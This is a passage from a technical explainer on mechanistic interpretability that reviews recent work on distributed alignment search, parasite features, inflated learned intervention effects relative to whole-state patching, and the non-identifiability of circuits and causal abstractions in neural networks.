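Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of these problems correctly, so its ordinary outputs don't show that the algorithm might be wrong. Plain rotations fitted the variable poorly, and *MIB* reports 65% accuracy for DAS in its best layer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the same accuracy for a variant of DAS with a simple non-linear step. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained their own map on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 others. It succeeded in many layers and did best in layer 20. Someone who looked only at the accuracy would probably conclude that the extra flexibility had revealed the carry.

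A control experiment makes that conclusion hard to maintain. The researchers kept the same carry variable but changed its supposed effect, so that switching it on should raise the answer by n and switching it off should lower it by n. They trained a map for each n from 1 to 9, and all nine reached at least 96.6% accuracy. Carrying a one should not add 7 to a sum, so if the method succeeds equally well for 7, its success for 10 is little evidence that the network uses this variable. The control doesn't prove that the map for 10 is parasitic, since a network with a real carry variable might allow the other nine maps as well.

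### Intervention landscapes

To see how the maps worked, Sutter, Yao and colleagues drew what they call intervention landscapes. They moved randomly chosen test prompts to points all over the plane of the two learned coordinates and recorded how the output changed at each point. They also marked where the prompts lie without intervention.

In the gender task, masculine and feminine prompts formed separate groups along one diagonal of the plane. The output changed along the other diagonal, towards plural verbs on one side and singular verbs on the other. The addition task showed the same pattern, with regions where the answer rose or fell by 10. In both tasks, the original prompts all lay in a region where the output did not change.

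The example with "man" and "woman" has the same geometry. In the coordinates g and n − g, the two words lie at (−1, 0) and (1, −2), on a falling diagonal. The two coordinates sum to n, so the output changes along the rising diagonal.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on real subject-verb agreement, where it scored 4.3 in layer 2. Singular and plural prompts now lay in the regions for singular and plural verbs. A single direction could both separate the prompts and steer the output, as we would expect if the network uses subject number to choose the verb.

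The directions in the parasitic landscapes are described as orthogonal, but a right angle in the learned coordinates means little by itself, because an invertible linear map can change the angle between two directions. It is more useful to check whether the two groups of prompts lie in different output regions, because that does not depend on the coordinates.

The result in the gender task was almost inevitable, because all the subjects were singular and so had to start on the singular side. The choice of prompts can also hide a parasite feature. If we tested only "man" and "women", the states would be (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Each group would lie in its own output region, and the landscape would look faithful even though gender had no effect on the verb.

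The addition landscape is more informative, because half of the algorithm's predictions could have separated the prompts. A real carry variable should also have no further effect when set to true in a sum that already carries. If the region for +10 is as uniform as the description suggests, moving "27 plus 64" there would give 101, which neither value of the carry variable predicts. Strictly speaking, such a direction doesn't meet the preprint's definition of a steering direction for this algorithm, because it shifts the answer instead of setting it to a fixed value.

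### Removing the two dimensions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues also removed the plane that the map had found for addition by setting the hidden state's component in that plane to zero in layer 20. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed a random plane instead, accuracy averaged 99.12% across ten random planes, with a variation of 0.13 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the plane is not the only place where the network stores the carry. If the last digits are evenly distributed, 45 of their 100 possible combinations produce a carry. A network that lost all information about the carry could do no better than never carrying, so its accuracy would drop to about 55%.

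It is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the plane at all. The network may hold the same information elsewhere, or later layers may compensate for the loss, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge. The small drop is also larger than we would expect from the random planes. If the 0.13 is a standard deviation, 98.8% is about two and a half standard deviations below their average. So the plane may contribute slightly to addition, though far less than the control over the tens digit that the patch suggests.

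The network could have a carry variable even if the map is parasitic. Several directions may separate sums that carry from sums that don't, and training only needs to find one that it can join to a steering direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues say the network may still represent the carry in a non-linear form.

### When are two directions unrelated?

Sutter, Yao and colleagues give two conditions that should usually be enough for causal independence, which they do not define. The first condition, on the data, is that the two directions carry conceptually distinct and causally unrelated properties, so a competent model should process them separately. The second, on the hidden state, is that moving along the discriminative direction does not affect the decision boundary that the steering direction sets.

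Gender and verb number clearly meet the first condition in English, but the carry and the tens digit do not, because one determines the other under the rules of addition. The case for a parasite feature in the addition task therefore depends on the second condition. The landscape, the control with other values of n and the ablation together make it likely that the map joined two directions that are separate in the network. But an inactive backup route could produce much the same results, and without a definition of independence it isn't clear how to classify one.

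This uncertainty also makes it hard to distinguish parasite features from dormant pathways. Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat the illusions that Makelov and colleagues describe as a special case of parasite features. But a parasite feature doesn't require a disconnected or dormant direction. For example, a model can use gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it uses number whenever it chooses a verb.

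We can see the difference by adding plural subjects to the two-number example. "Men" has the state (−1, 1) and "women" has (1, 1). The second number now varies across ordinary inputs and determines the verb each time, so the steering direction is active, unlike h2 in the three-unit network.

Tests for dormant pathways can therefore miss a parasite feature. Patching "woman" into "man" gives (1, 1), the ordinary state for "women", so a check for states the network never produces would not flag it. The patched state is divergent only in Grant and colleagues' stricter sense, because the patch was meant to imitate a feminine singular subject and no such subject produces (1, 1). Removing the null-space part of the direction may not help in a real model either, since later layers read gender for other purposes.

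Whether a steering direction counts as active depends on which inputs we call ordinary. If we consider only the singular subjects in the gender task, verb number never varies, and its direction looks dormant. It becomes active once we include plural subjects. For addition, the preprint doesn't identify any ordinary input on which the steering direction is active. The prompts all lie where it has no effect, and removing the whole plane that contains it barely affects performance. This result suggests that the network doesn't need the plane, and it also makes the steering direction less likely to be active in ordinary addition. The apparent carry variable may therefore work through a dormant pathway, unless the direction turns out to be active on other kinds of text.

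## Effects that come from the training objective

In the experiment with names in GPT-2 small, patching one trained direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than replacing the whole residual stream. Many published results show the same pattern. On *CausalGym*, the benchmark of linguistic tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as replacing the whole state. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a part of the state carries a variable, because a part cannot carry more of the variable than the whole that contains it.

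Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, argue that most of this surplus comes from the way researchers train the direction. They compare every learned effect with the effect of whole-state patching, which replaces the entire state at a location with its value on the source input. Whole-state patching involves no training, so no training objective can influence its result. They call a learned effect inflated if it is larger than that of whole-state patching at the same location, and call the difference the excess.

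### How a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz measure the output by the log odds of the source's answer against the base's answer. Let D be the source's hidden state minus the base's, and let w be the gradient of the log odds, which lists how fast they change as each number in the state increases. If we add a small vector v to the state, the log odds change by about the dot product w·v. This first-order approximation is exact when the later layers are linear.

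Whole-state patching moves the state by D, so its effect is w·D. Patching along a direction d of length 1 moves the state by (d·D)d, so its effect is

(w·d)(d·D).

The factor d·D measures how far apart the two inputs are along d, and w·d measures how strongly the output responds to movement along d.

Now take a full set of perpendicular directions, d1 to dn. D is the sum of its parts along them, so

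w·D = (w·d1)(d1·D) + … + (w·dn)(dn·D).

The effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

To find the largest possible effect, let θ be the angle between w and D, and let d lie between them at an angle φ from D. The effect of d is

|w||D| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = |w||D| (cos θ + cos(2φ − θ))/2.

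This is largest when φ = θ/2, so the best direction lies exactly halfway between D and w. Its effect is

(w·D + |w||D|)/2,

which is larger than w·D unless w and D point the same way. Directions outside the plane of w and D have smaller effects.

For example, let D = (1, 0) and w = (0.5, 0.87), two vectors of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees. Patching the whole state changes the output by 0.5. Patching along the halfway direction, (0.87, 0.5), moves the state by (0.75, 0.43) and changes the output by 0.75. The inputs don't differ in the second coordinate, but this patch moves the state 0.43 along it, which affects the output. The remaining part of D, (0.25, −0.43), cancels that movement and changes the output by −0.25.

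| Angle between w and D | Whole state | Best direction | Remaining part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.59 | −0.41 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

At 90 degrees, whole-state patching has no effect but the best direction has an effect of 0.5, as in the dormant-pathway case. The angle is also 90 degrees in the example with "man" and "woman", where D = (2, 0) and w = (0, 1). The formula gives a largest effect of 1 for these values, which is why the best rotation raised verb number only from −1 to 0.

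In practice, researchers use the same direction for many pairs of inputs. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore average (wDᵀ + Dwᵀ)/2 over all pairs to get a matrix M. The average effect of a direction d is dᵀMd, and the largest average effect is M's largest eigenvalue. The average effect of whole-state patching is M's trace, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues. Researchers can compute all of these numbers before any training.

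In some cases, patching a single direction cannot have a larger average effect than patching the whole state. For example, suppose w and D are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1 on each pair, but patching any single direction has an average effect of at most 0.5, because increasing its effect on one pair reduces its effect on the other by the same amount.

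### Why cross-entropy favours larger effects

In DAS, the algorithm specifies which answer the patched network should give, but not how probable that answer should be. Researchers usually train the direction with cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the required answer. This loss reaches zero only when p = 1.

Suppose only two answers are possible, and the log odds of the source's answer are −2 on the base input and 2 on the source input. The natural effect of switching inputs is then 4, which gives that answer a probability of 0.88 and a cross-entropy of 0.13. An effect of 8 raises the probability to 0.998 and lowers the loss to 0.002, so training will favor a direction with twice the natural effect if one exists.

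By contrast, a squared error aimed at the natural effect increases when the trained effect exceeds it. If the natural effect is 4, the error is (4 − 4)² = 0 for a trained effect of 4 and (8 − 4)² = 16 for a trained effect of 8.

But more than one direction can reach the natural effect. In the 60-degree example, patching along D, the direction in which the inputs differ, and patching along w, the direction to which the output responds, both give exactly 0.5. A loss that depends only on the size of the effect is therefore the same for both.

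### Fourteen models with the same starting directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks from six published sources, in fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the readout, the last layer's state at the final position. The network computes its answer from this state alone, so patching the whole state reproduces the output for the source input exactly. The patch's effect therefore equals the total effect T, the change in the log odds when the whole input changes.

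For each task and model, they trained single directions with several losses, using the same three random starting directions and the same order of training pairs for each loss. Of the 1,168 combinations of task and model with usable data, 1,124 had some single direction whose effect reliably exceeded T. The direction trained with cross-entropy did so in 1,096, and its median effect was between 1.64 T and 3.00 T, depending on the model. When the loss was the squared error between the effect and T, the median distance from T was 3.0%.

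One of their examples uses a film review template from Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. The model reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" and should continue with "great". The source review uses negative words and should lead to "terrible". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, DAS with cross-entropy changed the log odds by 2.98 T, about three times as much as replacing the entire review.

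The geometry predicts an effect of about this size. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change of state and the gradient was 79.7 degrees. At 80 degrees, the best direction has 3.4 times the effect of the whole state. The angle measured on the training pairs predicted the largest possible effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2-9B, which passes its final scores through a function that limits their size.

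The experiment also makes several other explanations unlikely:

- Longer training did not bring the effect back to T. After ten passes through the data instead of one, cross-entropy gave much the same results.

- Unrelated differences between the inputs might lower T. In *CausalGym*'s number-agreement tasks, the base might contain "senators" and the source "minister", so the word changes as well as its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that differed only in number, and the median effects were still 1.20 T to 2.14 T.

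- Memorisation of particular inputs cannot explain the excess either, because it persisted on new prompts and new sentence templates. A test on new inputs removes what is specific to the training examples, but all inputs can share the same movement along w.

The exceptions also fit this explanation. In 28 cases, some direction could exceed T but training with cross-entropy did not find one. In 27 of these, the task was one where the base's answer was always "ever", to which the models gave a median probability of at most 0.006. A direction could still increase the log odds a lot by making "ever" even less likely, but this hardly changes the cross-entropy, so training did little to encourage it.

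Using a larger subspace doesn't remove the excess. In the name task with twenty names, no single direction exceeded T in any model, much as in the example with two pairs, but DAS with 16 dimensions exceeded T in every case.

All of this can go undetected in interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which only measures which answer scores highest. If whole-state patching changes every answer, a direction with three times the effect gets the same perfect score. Where whole-state patching fails on some pairs, the direction's extra effect can raise IIA above the network's own accuracy. At the readout, DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in 555 of the 1,103 cases where its effect exceeded T. The extra effect may also explain why a rotation sometimes scored higher than the Pythia model on the name task.

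### Inside the network

Most locations in a network carry only part of the total effect. In the film review, the adjective and the verb both express the sentiment, so patching either word in an early layer moves the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured G, the effect of patching the whole state at each location, and compared the learned directions with G.

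They did this in the six smallest models, at every second layer and at the end of each part of the sentence. Of the 18,221 locations that a change of input could reach, 16,489 showed a significantly larger effect from DAS than from whole-state patching. The median excess at those locations was 0.14 T, much smaller than at the readout.

The excess can be far larger than G. At the verb "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, whole-state patching moved the answer by 0.09 T, while DAS moved it by 0.86 T. By that layer, the network has passed most of the sentiment to later words, so the verb's state no longer matters much. But the learned direction makes the last position attend more to the verb. When Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention at its base-run values, the effect of DAS fell to 0.09 T.

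Across all locations, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the total effect of whole-state patching. At 4,300 locations, DAS had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not, even when combined with patching one other part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

Changing the loss target changed the results here too. A squared error aimed at T still produced an excess, because it trains each location to have the effect of the whole input. With the same loss aimed at G, the effects were close to G. This is expected, but it confirms that the objective largely determines the size of a learned effect.

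Patching along a single direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state, even when the direction isn't trained. With the name tasks excluded, patching along the average difference between the two groups of states gave 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the direction halfway between these two gave 2.11 times. The excess therefore comes from the choice of direction, and training with cross-entropy tends to produce directions of this kind.

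### Matching the source's distribution

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also change the objective in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, but mainly to improve steering, the use of interventions to control a model's behaviour. They argue that the strong objectives steering methods have taken from fine-tuning encourage overfitting and sometimes lead to unnatural text. They also argue that good steering needs to find the model's own mechanisms instead of imposing a preference from outside.

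Concept DAS (CDAS) keeps the patch used in DAS but trains it to match the network's full next-token distribution on the source input. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only when they are the same. Making the right answer more likely than it is on the source input therefore increases the loss.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the median effect of CDAS at the readout ranged from 0.91 T to 1.06 T across models, much closer to T than cross-entropy's. Individual cases ranged from −0.15 T to 1.95 T because the loss compares whole distributions, not just the two answers in the measurement.

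Inside the network, CDAS has the same problem as the squared error aimed at T. Its target is the output of the complete source run, even if the patched location contributes nothing to that output. CDAS produced a significant positive effect at 3,720 of the 4,630 locations where whole-state patching had none. Matching the source's output is a natural target at the readout, but not at a location that carries only part of the information.

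### Two published results

*CausalGym* uses the log odds measure described earlier to rank seven methods of finding a direction, with whole-state patching as a baseline. In Pythia-1B, DAS scored 10.74 on average, and the next best method, a linear probe, scored 3.66. Patching along the DAS direction therefore multiplied the odds by about 46,000, compared with about 39 for the probe. *CausalGym* attributes much of this lead to DAS having access to the model's outputs during training.

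Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published scores by those for whole-state patching. The median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of nine model sizes. They also found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and the source, which affected the 19 of 29 tasks where the two sentences can differ in length. They corrected the error and reran the five smallest models on those tasks. The directions computed from the average difference between groups rose to 0.96 to 0.98 times the score for whole-state patching, while DAS remained at 1.9 to 3.7 times. The error had therefore made some rival methods look worse than they were, but it did not cause DAS to score higher than whole-state patching.

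The benchmark's account of where information travels held up better. In the task where the model has to choose "any" after a sentence beginning with "No", *CausalGym* describes how the negation moves through several later words. Whole-state patching shows the same route in Pythia-1B. But DAS also gives effects of 1.1 T to 1.4 T at "No" in layers where whole-state patching has an effect of at most 0.06 T. A map based on DAS alone therefore makes the negation seem to stay at "No" through more layers than it does.

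The other result is from Tigges and colleagues, whose DAS direction for sentiment in film reviews scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4B. A score of 100% is the full change in the logit difference between the two inputs. Their code patched the direction at every position of a layer, and patching the whole state at those positions gives exactly 100%.

This is weaker evidence than the *CausalGym* scores. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code and got 114.7%, with an uncertainty range of 85.0% to 137.4%. The range included 100% for six of the seven models and was below 100% for the other. The code also trained the direction only at the adjective, so it did not optimize the effect of patching every position. The published figure exceeds the whole-state effect, but we can't tell whether the excess is reliable.

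### A check beside every learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location. Inside the network, also measure how much the location adds when patched together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer. Choose between these on the training pairs, and use the larger as the reference.

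2. Divide the learned effect by the reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the trained direction and don't treat it as stronger evidence about the location.

3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not take a learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The results for the film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B are below, in multiples of T.

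| Patched location | DAS | Whole-state reference | DAS with attention held |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

The check needs no further training. It takes at most five patched runs per test pair at each location, plus some runs on the training pairs to choose the reference. It would expose the parasite feature in the example with "man" and "woman", because copying the whole state of "woman" into "man" leaves verb number at −1 and doesn't change the verb.

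### Where the comparison is less reliable

The derivation ignores the curvature of the network's response. This makes little difference at the readout, except in Gemma-2-9B, where the largest measured effect exceeded the prediction in 47 of 71 tasks. Inside the network, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 locations, mostly by changing attention. The theory therefore explains why an excess is possible but does not reliably predict its size inside the network. The comparison with whole-state patching doesn't depend on the approximation, because Tanyel and Ayvaz measured both effects by running the network.

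Whole-state patching is less clearly the right reference at a location that carries only part of the information. Suppose five positions each hold a copy of a true-or-false value, and the output follows the majority. Switching one or two copies never changes the output, so the reference is zero at every position, although the network uses all five. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their reference misses effects that depend on three or more parts of the sentence together.

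Whole-state patching at such a location also combines source states with base states in a way that may never occur on an ordinary input. In Pythia-410M, patching the adjective and verb of the film review together changed the output by more than 120% of T, so even without training, a patch can move the output further than the source input does.

The comparison also assumes that the algorithm predicts the source's own answer, as it does in all of these tasks. This may not hold when the algorithm has several variables. In the running example of the hierarchical equality task, swapping L alone changes the output but swapping the whole state does not, so a subspace that holds L must score higher than the whole state. The same applies to the carry in addition, where the algorithm predicts 81 but the source's answer is 29. A higher score alone therefore does not show that a direction is wrong.

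A direction can also be wrong when its effect equals the reference. In the three-unit network, patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives D = (4, 0, 4) and w = (0, 2, 1). Patching the whole state raises the output by 4, and so does patching along either h3 or the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, so both directions have a ratio of exactly 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction corresponds to the variable.

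## Several causal models that fit the same network

The three-unit network has two directions that fit the same algorithm equally well. This is called non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence is equally compatible with several explanations. The term comes from statistics, where a model's parameters are identifiable if data can determine them uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that the usual interpretability tests almost never single out one explanation of a network's behaviour, even in networks with a handful of neurons.

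### Two decompositions of XOR

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. We can compute it as

(p and not q) or (q and not p),

which looks for an input that is true on its own, or as

(p or q) and not (p and q),

which checks that at least one input is true and then excludes the case where both are. The two algorithms agree on all four inputs but take different intermediate steps.

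Both fit the following small network. Its first layer computes

a = max(0, p − q), b = max(0, q − p) and c = max(0, p + q − 1).

The network's second layer computes d = a + b + c and e = c, and the output is true when d − e is above 0.5.

| Input (p, q) | a | b | c | d | e | d − e | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
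| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | false |

For the first algorithm, we match "p and not q" to a and "q and not p" to b. Since c cancels, d − e always equals a + b, so the output is true whenever a or b is 1. This holds even if a swap sets both to 1, as when we copy a from (1, 0) into (0, 1). For the second algorithm, we match "p or q" to d and "p and q" to e. The only new combination a swap can create is d = 0 with e = 1. Then d − e is −1 and the output is false, as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms therefore have an IIA of 1.

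The network's circuit is also non-identifiable. A circuit is a part of a network that reproduces the network's behaviour when we remove everything else. If we delete c and e, then d = a + b and the output is still right on all four inputs, so the network has more than one circuit.

A single circuit can also have more than one reading. In the smaller circuit, a and b are never both 1 on an ordinary input, so we could read d as "a or b" or as "exactly one of a and b". We can use a swap to distinguish these readings by setting both a and b to 1. Then d is 2 and the output is true, which supports "a or b".

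The three-unit network shows the remaining form, in which one algorithm fits in several places.

### Several true accounts, or one false one

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of account but name different algorithms or different locations. The two accounts of the XOR network are incompatible by this definition, yet both are faithful, because the network computes a and b and then regroups them into d and e. The network goes through c even though this detour doesn't change any answer. Someone who tested only one of the algorithms would correctly describe some of the steps and have no reason to suspect that there were others.

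Conversely, an explanation can be the only one that fits and still be unfaithful. Suppose a researcher studies the three-unit network but searches only the plane of h1 and h2. The only direction that fits perfectly there is the misleading one at 45 degrees, which works through the dormant unit h2.

Removing rival explanations is therefore a different task from removing misleading ones, and a method that does one may not do the other.

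### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried two strategies:

- Starting from circuits, they ran every possible sub-network on its own and kept those that made no errors. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to each neuron so that the gate's value matched the neuron's activation on the data.
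- Starting from algorithms, they wrote down formulas for XOR and tried to match the intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They kept the matchings with an IIA of 1.

The first strategy found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. For the second, only two algorithms were tested, by hand. Both fit the network, with 159 perfect matchings in total.

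Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matchings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect matching, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the counts, but the effect levelled off at about four gates. Imperfect training doesn't seem to be why so many explanations fit the same network, since many remained after training to a much lower error.

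These counts are a poor guide to how many substantially different explanations exist. The definition of a circuit doesn't require every neuron to be necessary, so adding a useless neuron can produce a new circuit.

Some of the readings differ in ways that interventions could settle. In one circuit with 24 readings, two first-layer neurons stand for "not both" and "neither". A later neuron can be read as "the first neuron or the second" or as a copy of the first. These readings differ only if "neither" is true while "not both" is false, which no input can produce. A researcher could create this combination with a swap and check the later neuron. The 45,500 explanations passed a test on ordinary inputs only, while the 159 matchings also passed the interventions.

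The search over algorithms was more selective than the totals suggest. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues enumerated 56 formulas, and only four fitted. All four start by checking whether both inputs are true and whether at least one is, and none checks for "p and not q". They differ in where they place negations and in whether they repeat a check.

It is harder to determine how far this applies to large networks, because a complete search of a language model is impossible. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few small layers alone. Attaching each of these to the complete first part of the network gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least as many.

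Two recent studies differ on whether alternative circuits are interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varies the statistics of the inputs while keeping the task the same, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The search returns circuits that differ in structure but are functionally interchangeable, so the differences may matter little. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make and reports circuits that are not interchangeable. This would be more serious, because the explanation would depend on the analyst's choices.

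### Four algorithms for comparing prices

Researchers can learn more from a good fit by testing other algorithms that solve the same task. Wu, Geiger and colleagues did this in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) with Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with seven billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked the model to say yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

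They used Boundless DAS to test four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. The table shows each algorithm's best IIA across the layers and positions they searched, and the approximate score with a random rotation instead of a trained one.

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
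| Left and right boundary | the same, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | the middle of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | the two limits of the range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check boundaries scored 0.36 to 0.40 above the random rotation, and the other two only 0.10 to 0.12 above it.

For example, the predictions differ when the base question is whether $3 is between $2 and $6 and the source question is whether $5 is between $4 and $9. Both answers are yes. The amount is above the lower limit in both questions, so swapping the variable that records this leaves the base answer at yes. Swapping the whole range changes the answer to no, because $3 is not between $4 and $9.

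A score of 0.90 alone might only mean that the search can make any sensible algorithm fit, as it could with unrestricted alignment maps. This is much less likely because two other algorithms that solve the task equally well scored low. The boundary algorithms could therefore have failed the test too, which is why scoring higher than rival algorithms is stronger evidence than a high score alone. In the carry experiment, by contrast, even the absurd versions fitted almost perfectly.

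Wu and colleagues also checked that the result wasn't specific to one prompt. They trained an alignment for the left boundary on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the original range and 0.95 on the new one. In a model with random weights, the best IIA was 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer, and it fell to zero in the robustness checks.

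The comparison is weaker than it looks in two respects. The two successful algorithms can both be true, because the first uses one of the second's two variables and is a less detailed version of it. The two unsuccessful ones store prices instead of true-or-false values, and prices may be harder to find with a rotation.

The search also covered only the part of the prompt from the amount onwards, so it would have missed the range if Alpaca stored it at the earlier words that state it. Each algorithm had its own trained subspace, so in principle all four could have fitted. Two scored low because the search found no suitable subspace for them, which does not show that the boundary checks exclude them.

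The comparison covers only algorithms that someone has proposed. Wu and colleagues write that a perfect IIA would identify a correct causal structure, but "perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

### Accepting several explanations, or choosing the simplest

If several explanations predict a network's behaviour and let us control it, we could accept them all, or use each on the inputs where it works. Méloux and colleagues consider this pragmatic position defensible. They compare it to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

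This works well for the XOR network, where the choice depends on the question. If e gets stuck at 0, the network wrongly outputs true for (1, 1). The algorithm with "p or q" and "p and q" predicts this error, while the other algorithm has no variable for e. The position works less well when two explanations make conflicting predictions that nobody has tested, because we don't yet know whether to accept both.

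Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this can solve the problem, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for having one more node. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor circuit sparsity narrowed the candidates to one.

Choosing the simplest account can also mean choosing the wrong one. The smallest circuit in the XOR network omits c and e and still gives the right answers, but it misdescribes how the network handles the input (1, 1). In that circuit d is 0 for this input, whereas in the complete network d is 1 and e cancels it.

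Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter versions of causal abstraction, which require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, could help. This would be an improvement, but the requirement needs careful wording because, in the XOR network, removing e alone changes at least one answer, while removing c and e together changes none.

### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

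Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid having to choose an explanation. They ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without asking what it is. Two interpretations are equivalent, in their sense, if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test compares networks M and N as follows:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. These variants should have the same interpretation as the original.
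2. Measure how similar two networks are by how well a linear map can convert the hidden states of each into those of the other.
3. Check whether a variant of M is more similar to another variant of M than to N, and do the same with the roles of M and N reversed.
4. Repeat this many times and let f be the share of comparisons in which a network is closer to its own variant. The score, called congruity, is 1 − |2f − 1|.

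If M and N share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer about half the time, so congruity is near 1. If its own variant is always closer, congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they had written. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its elements. With 100 variants of each, congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

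They then applied the test to the name task in GPT-2 and Pythia, where earlier work had found one circuit shared by the GPT-2 models and a different one shared by the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

The first result is more convincing because the correct grouping was known and the variants had different architectures and weights. Language models in the same family share much of their training data and design, which could make their hidden states similar even if they used different algorithms. The test also requires knowing which components can safely be changed. For the name task, Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits, so the test depends on an earlier choice among circuits.

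Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that relate the similarity of hidden states to the equivalence of interpretations. The bounds assume that small changes to a circuit have proportionately small effects on these states, and that the states preserve the relevant differences between circuits. The bounds are informative only if linear maps can approximately convert each layer's states into the output and back, which is doubtful for the early layers of a language model because they may not have computed the answer yet. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that linear comparisons may be unsuitable for states with a more complicated geometry.

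### Conditions for a unique causal graph

With strong enough assumptions, the data can determine a causal model almost completely. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) learn a high-level model from a network's activations instead of asking a researcher to propose one. They assume that neurons influence each other only through a small number of hidden factors, which serve as the algorithm's variables.

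Saulus and colleagues' main condition is that every factor has two anchors, one neuron that feeds into this factor and no other, and one neuron that receives input from this factor and no other. The first anchor influences exactly the neurons that its factor influences, so we can read the factor's outgoing connections from the anchor's. A neuron that feeds several factors influences the neurons of all of them. They prove that the anchors make the division into factors unique, apart from the numbering of the factors.

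This settles which factors connect to which neurons, but not what values the factors take. Any one-to-one relabelling of a factor's values fits equally well, unless we add assumptions such as linear rules.

The proof also assumes, as is common in research on learning causes from data, that there are no unmeasured common causes and that the data contain no independencies beyond those the causal graph implies. The XOR network violates the second assumption because the effects of c through d and e cancel exactly. Language models are likely to violate it too, because each neuron's value is fully determined by earlier values, and deterministic relations often create extra independencies.

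The method also relies on knowing the number of factors, which nobody knows for a language model. Saulus and colleagues think anchors are plausible in large networks, where some neurons may contribute to only one concept, but they don't test this in a language model.

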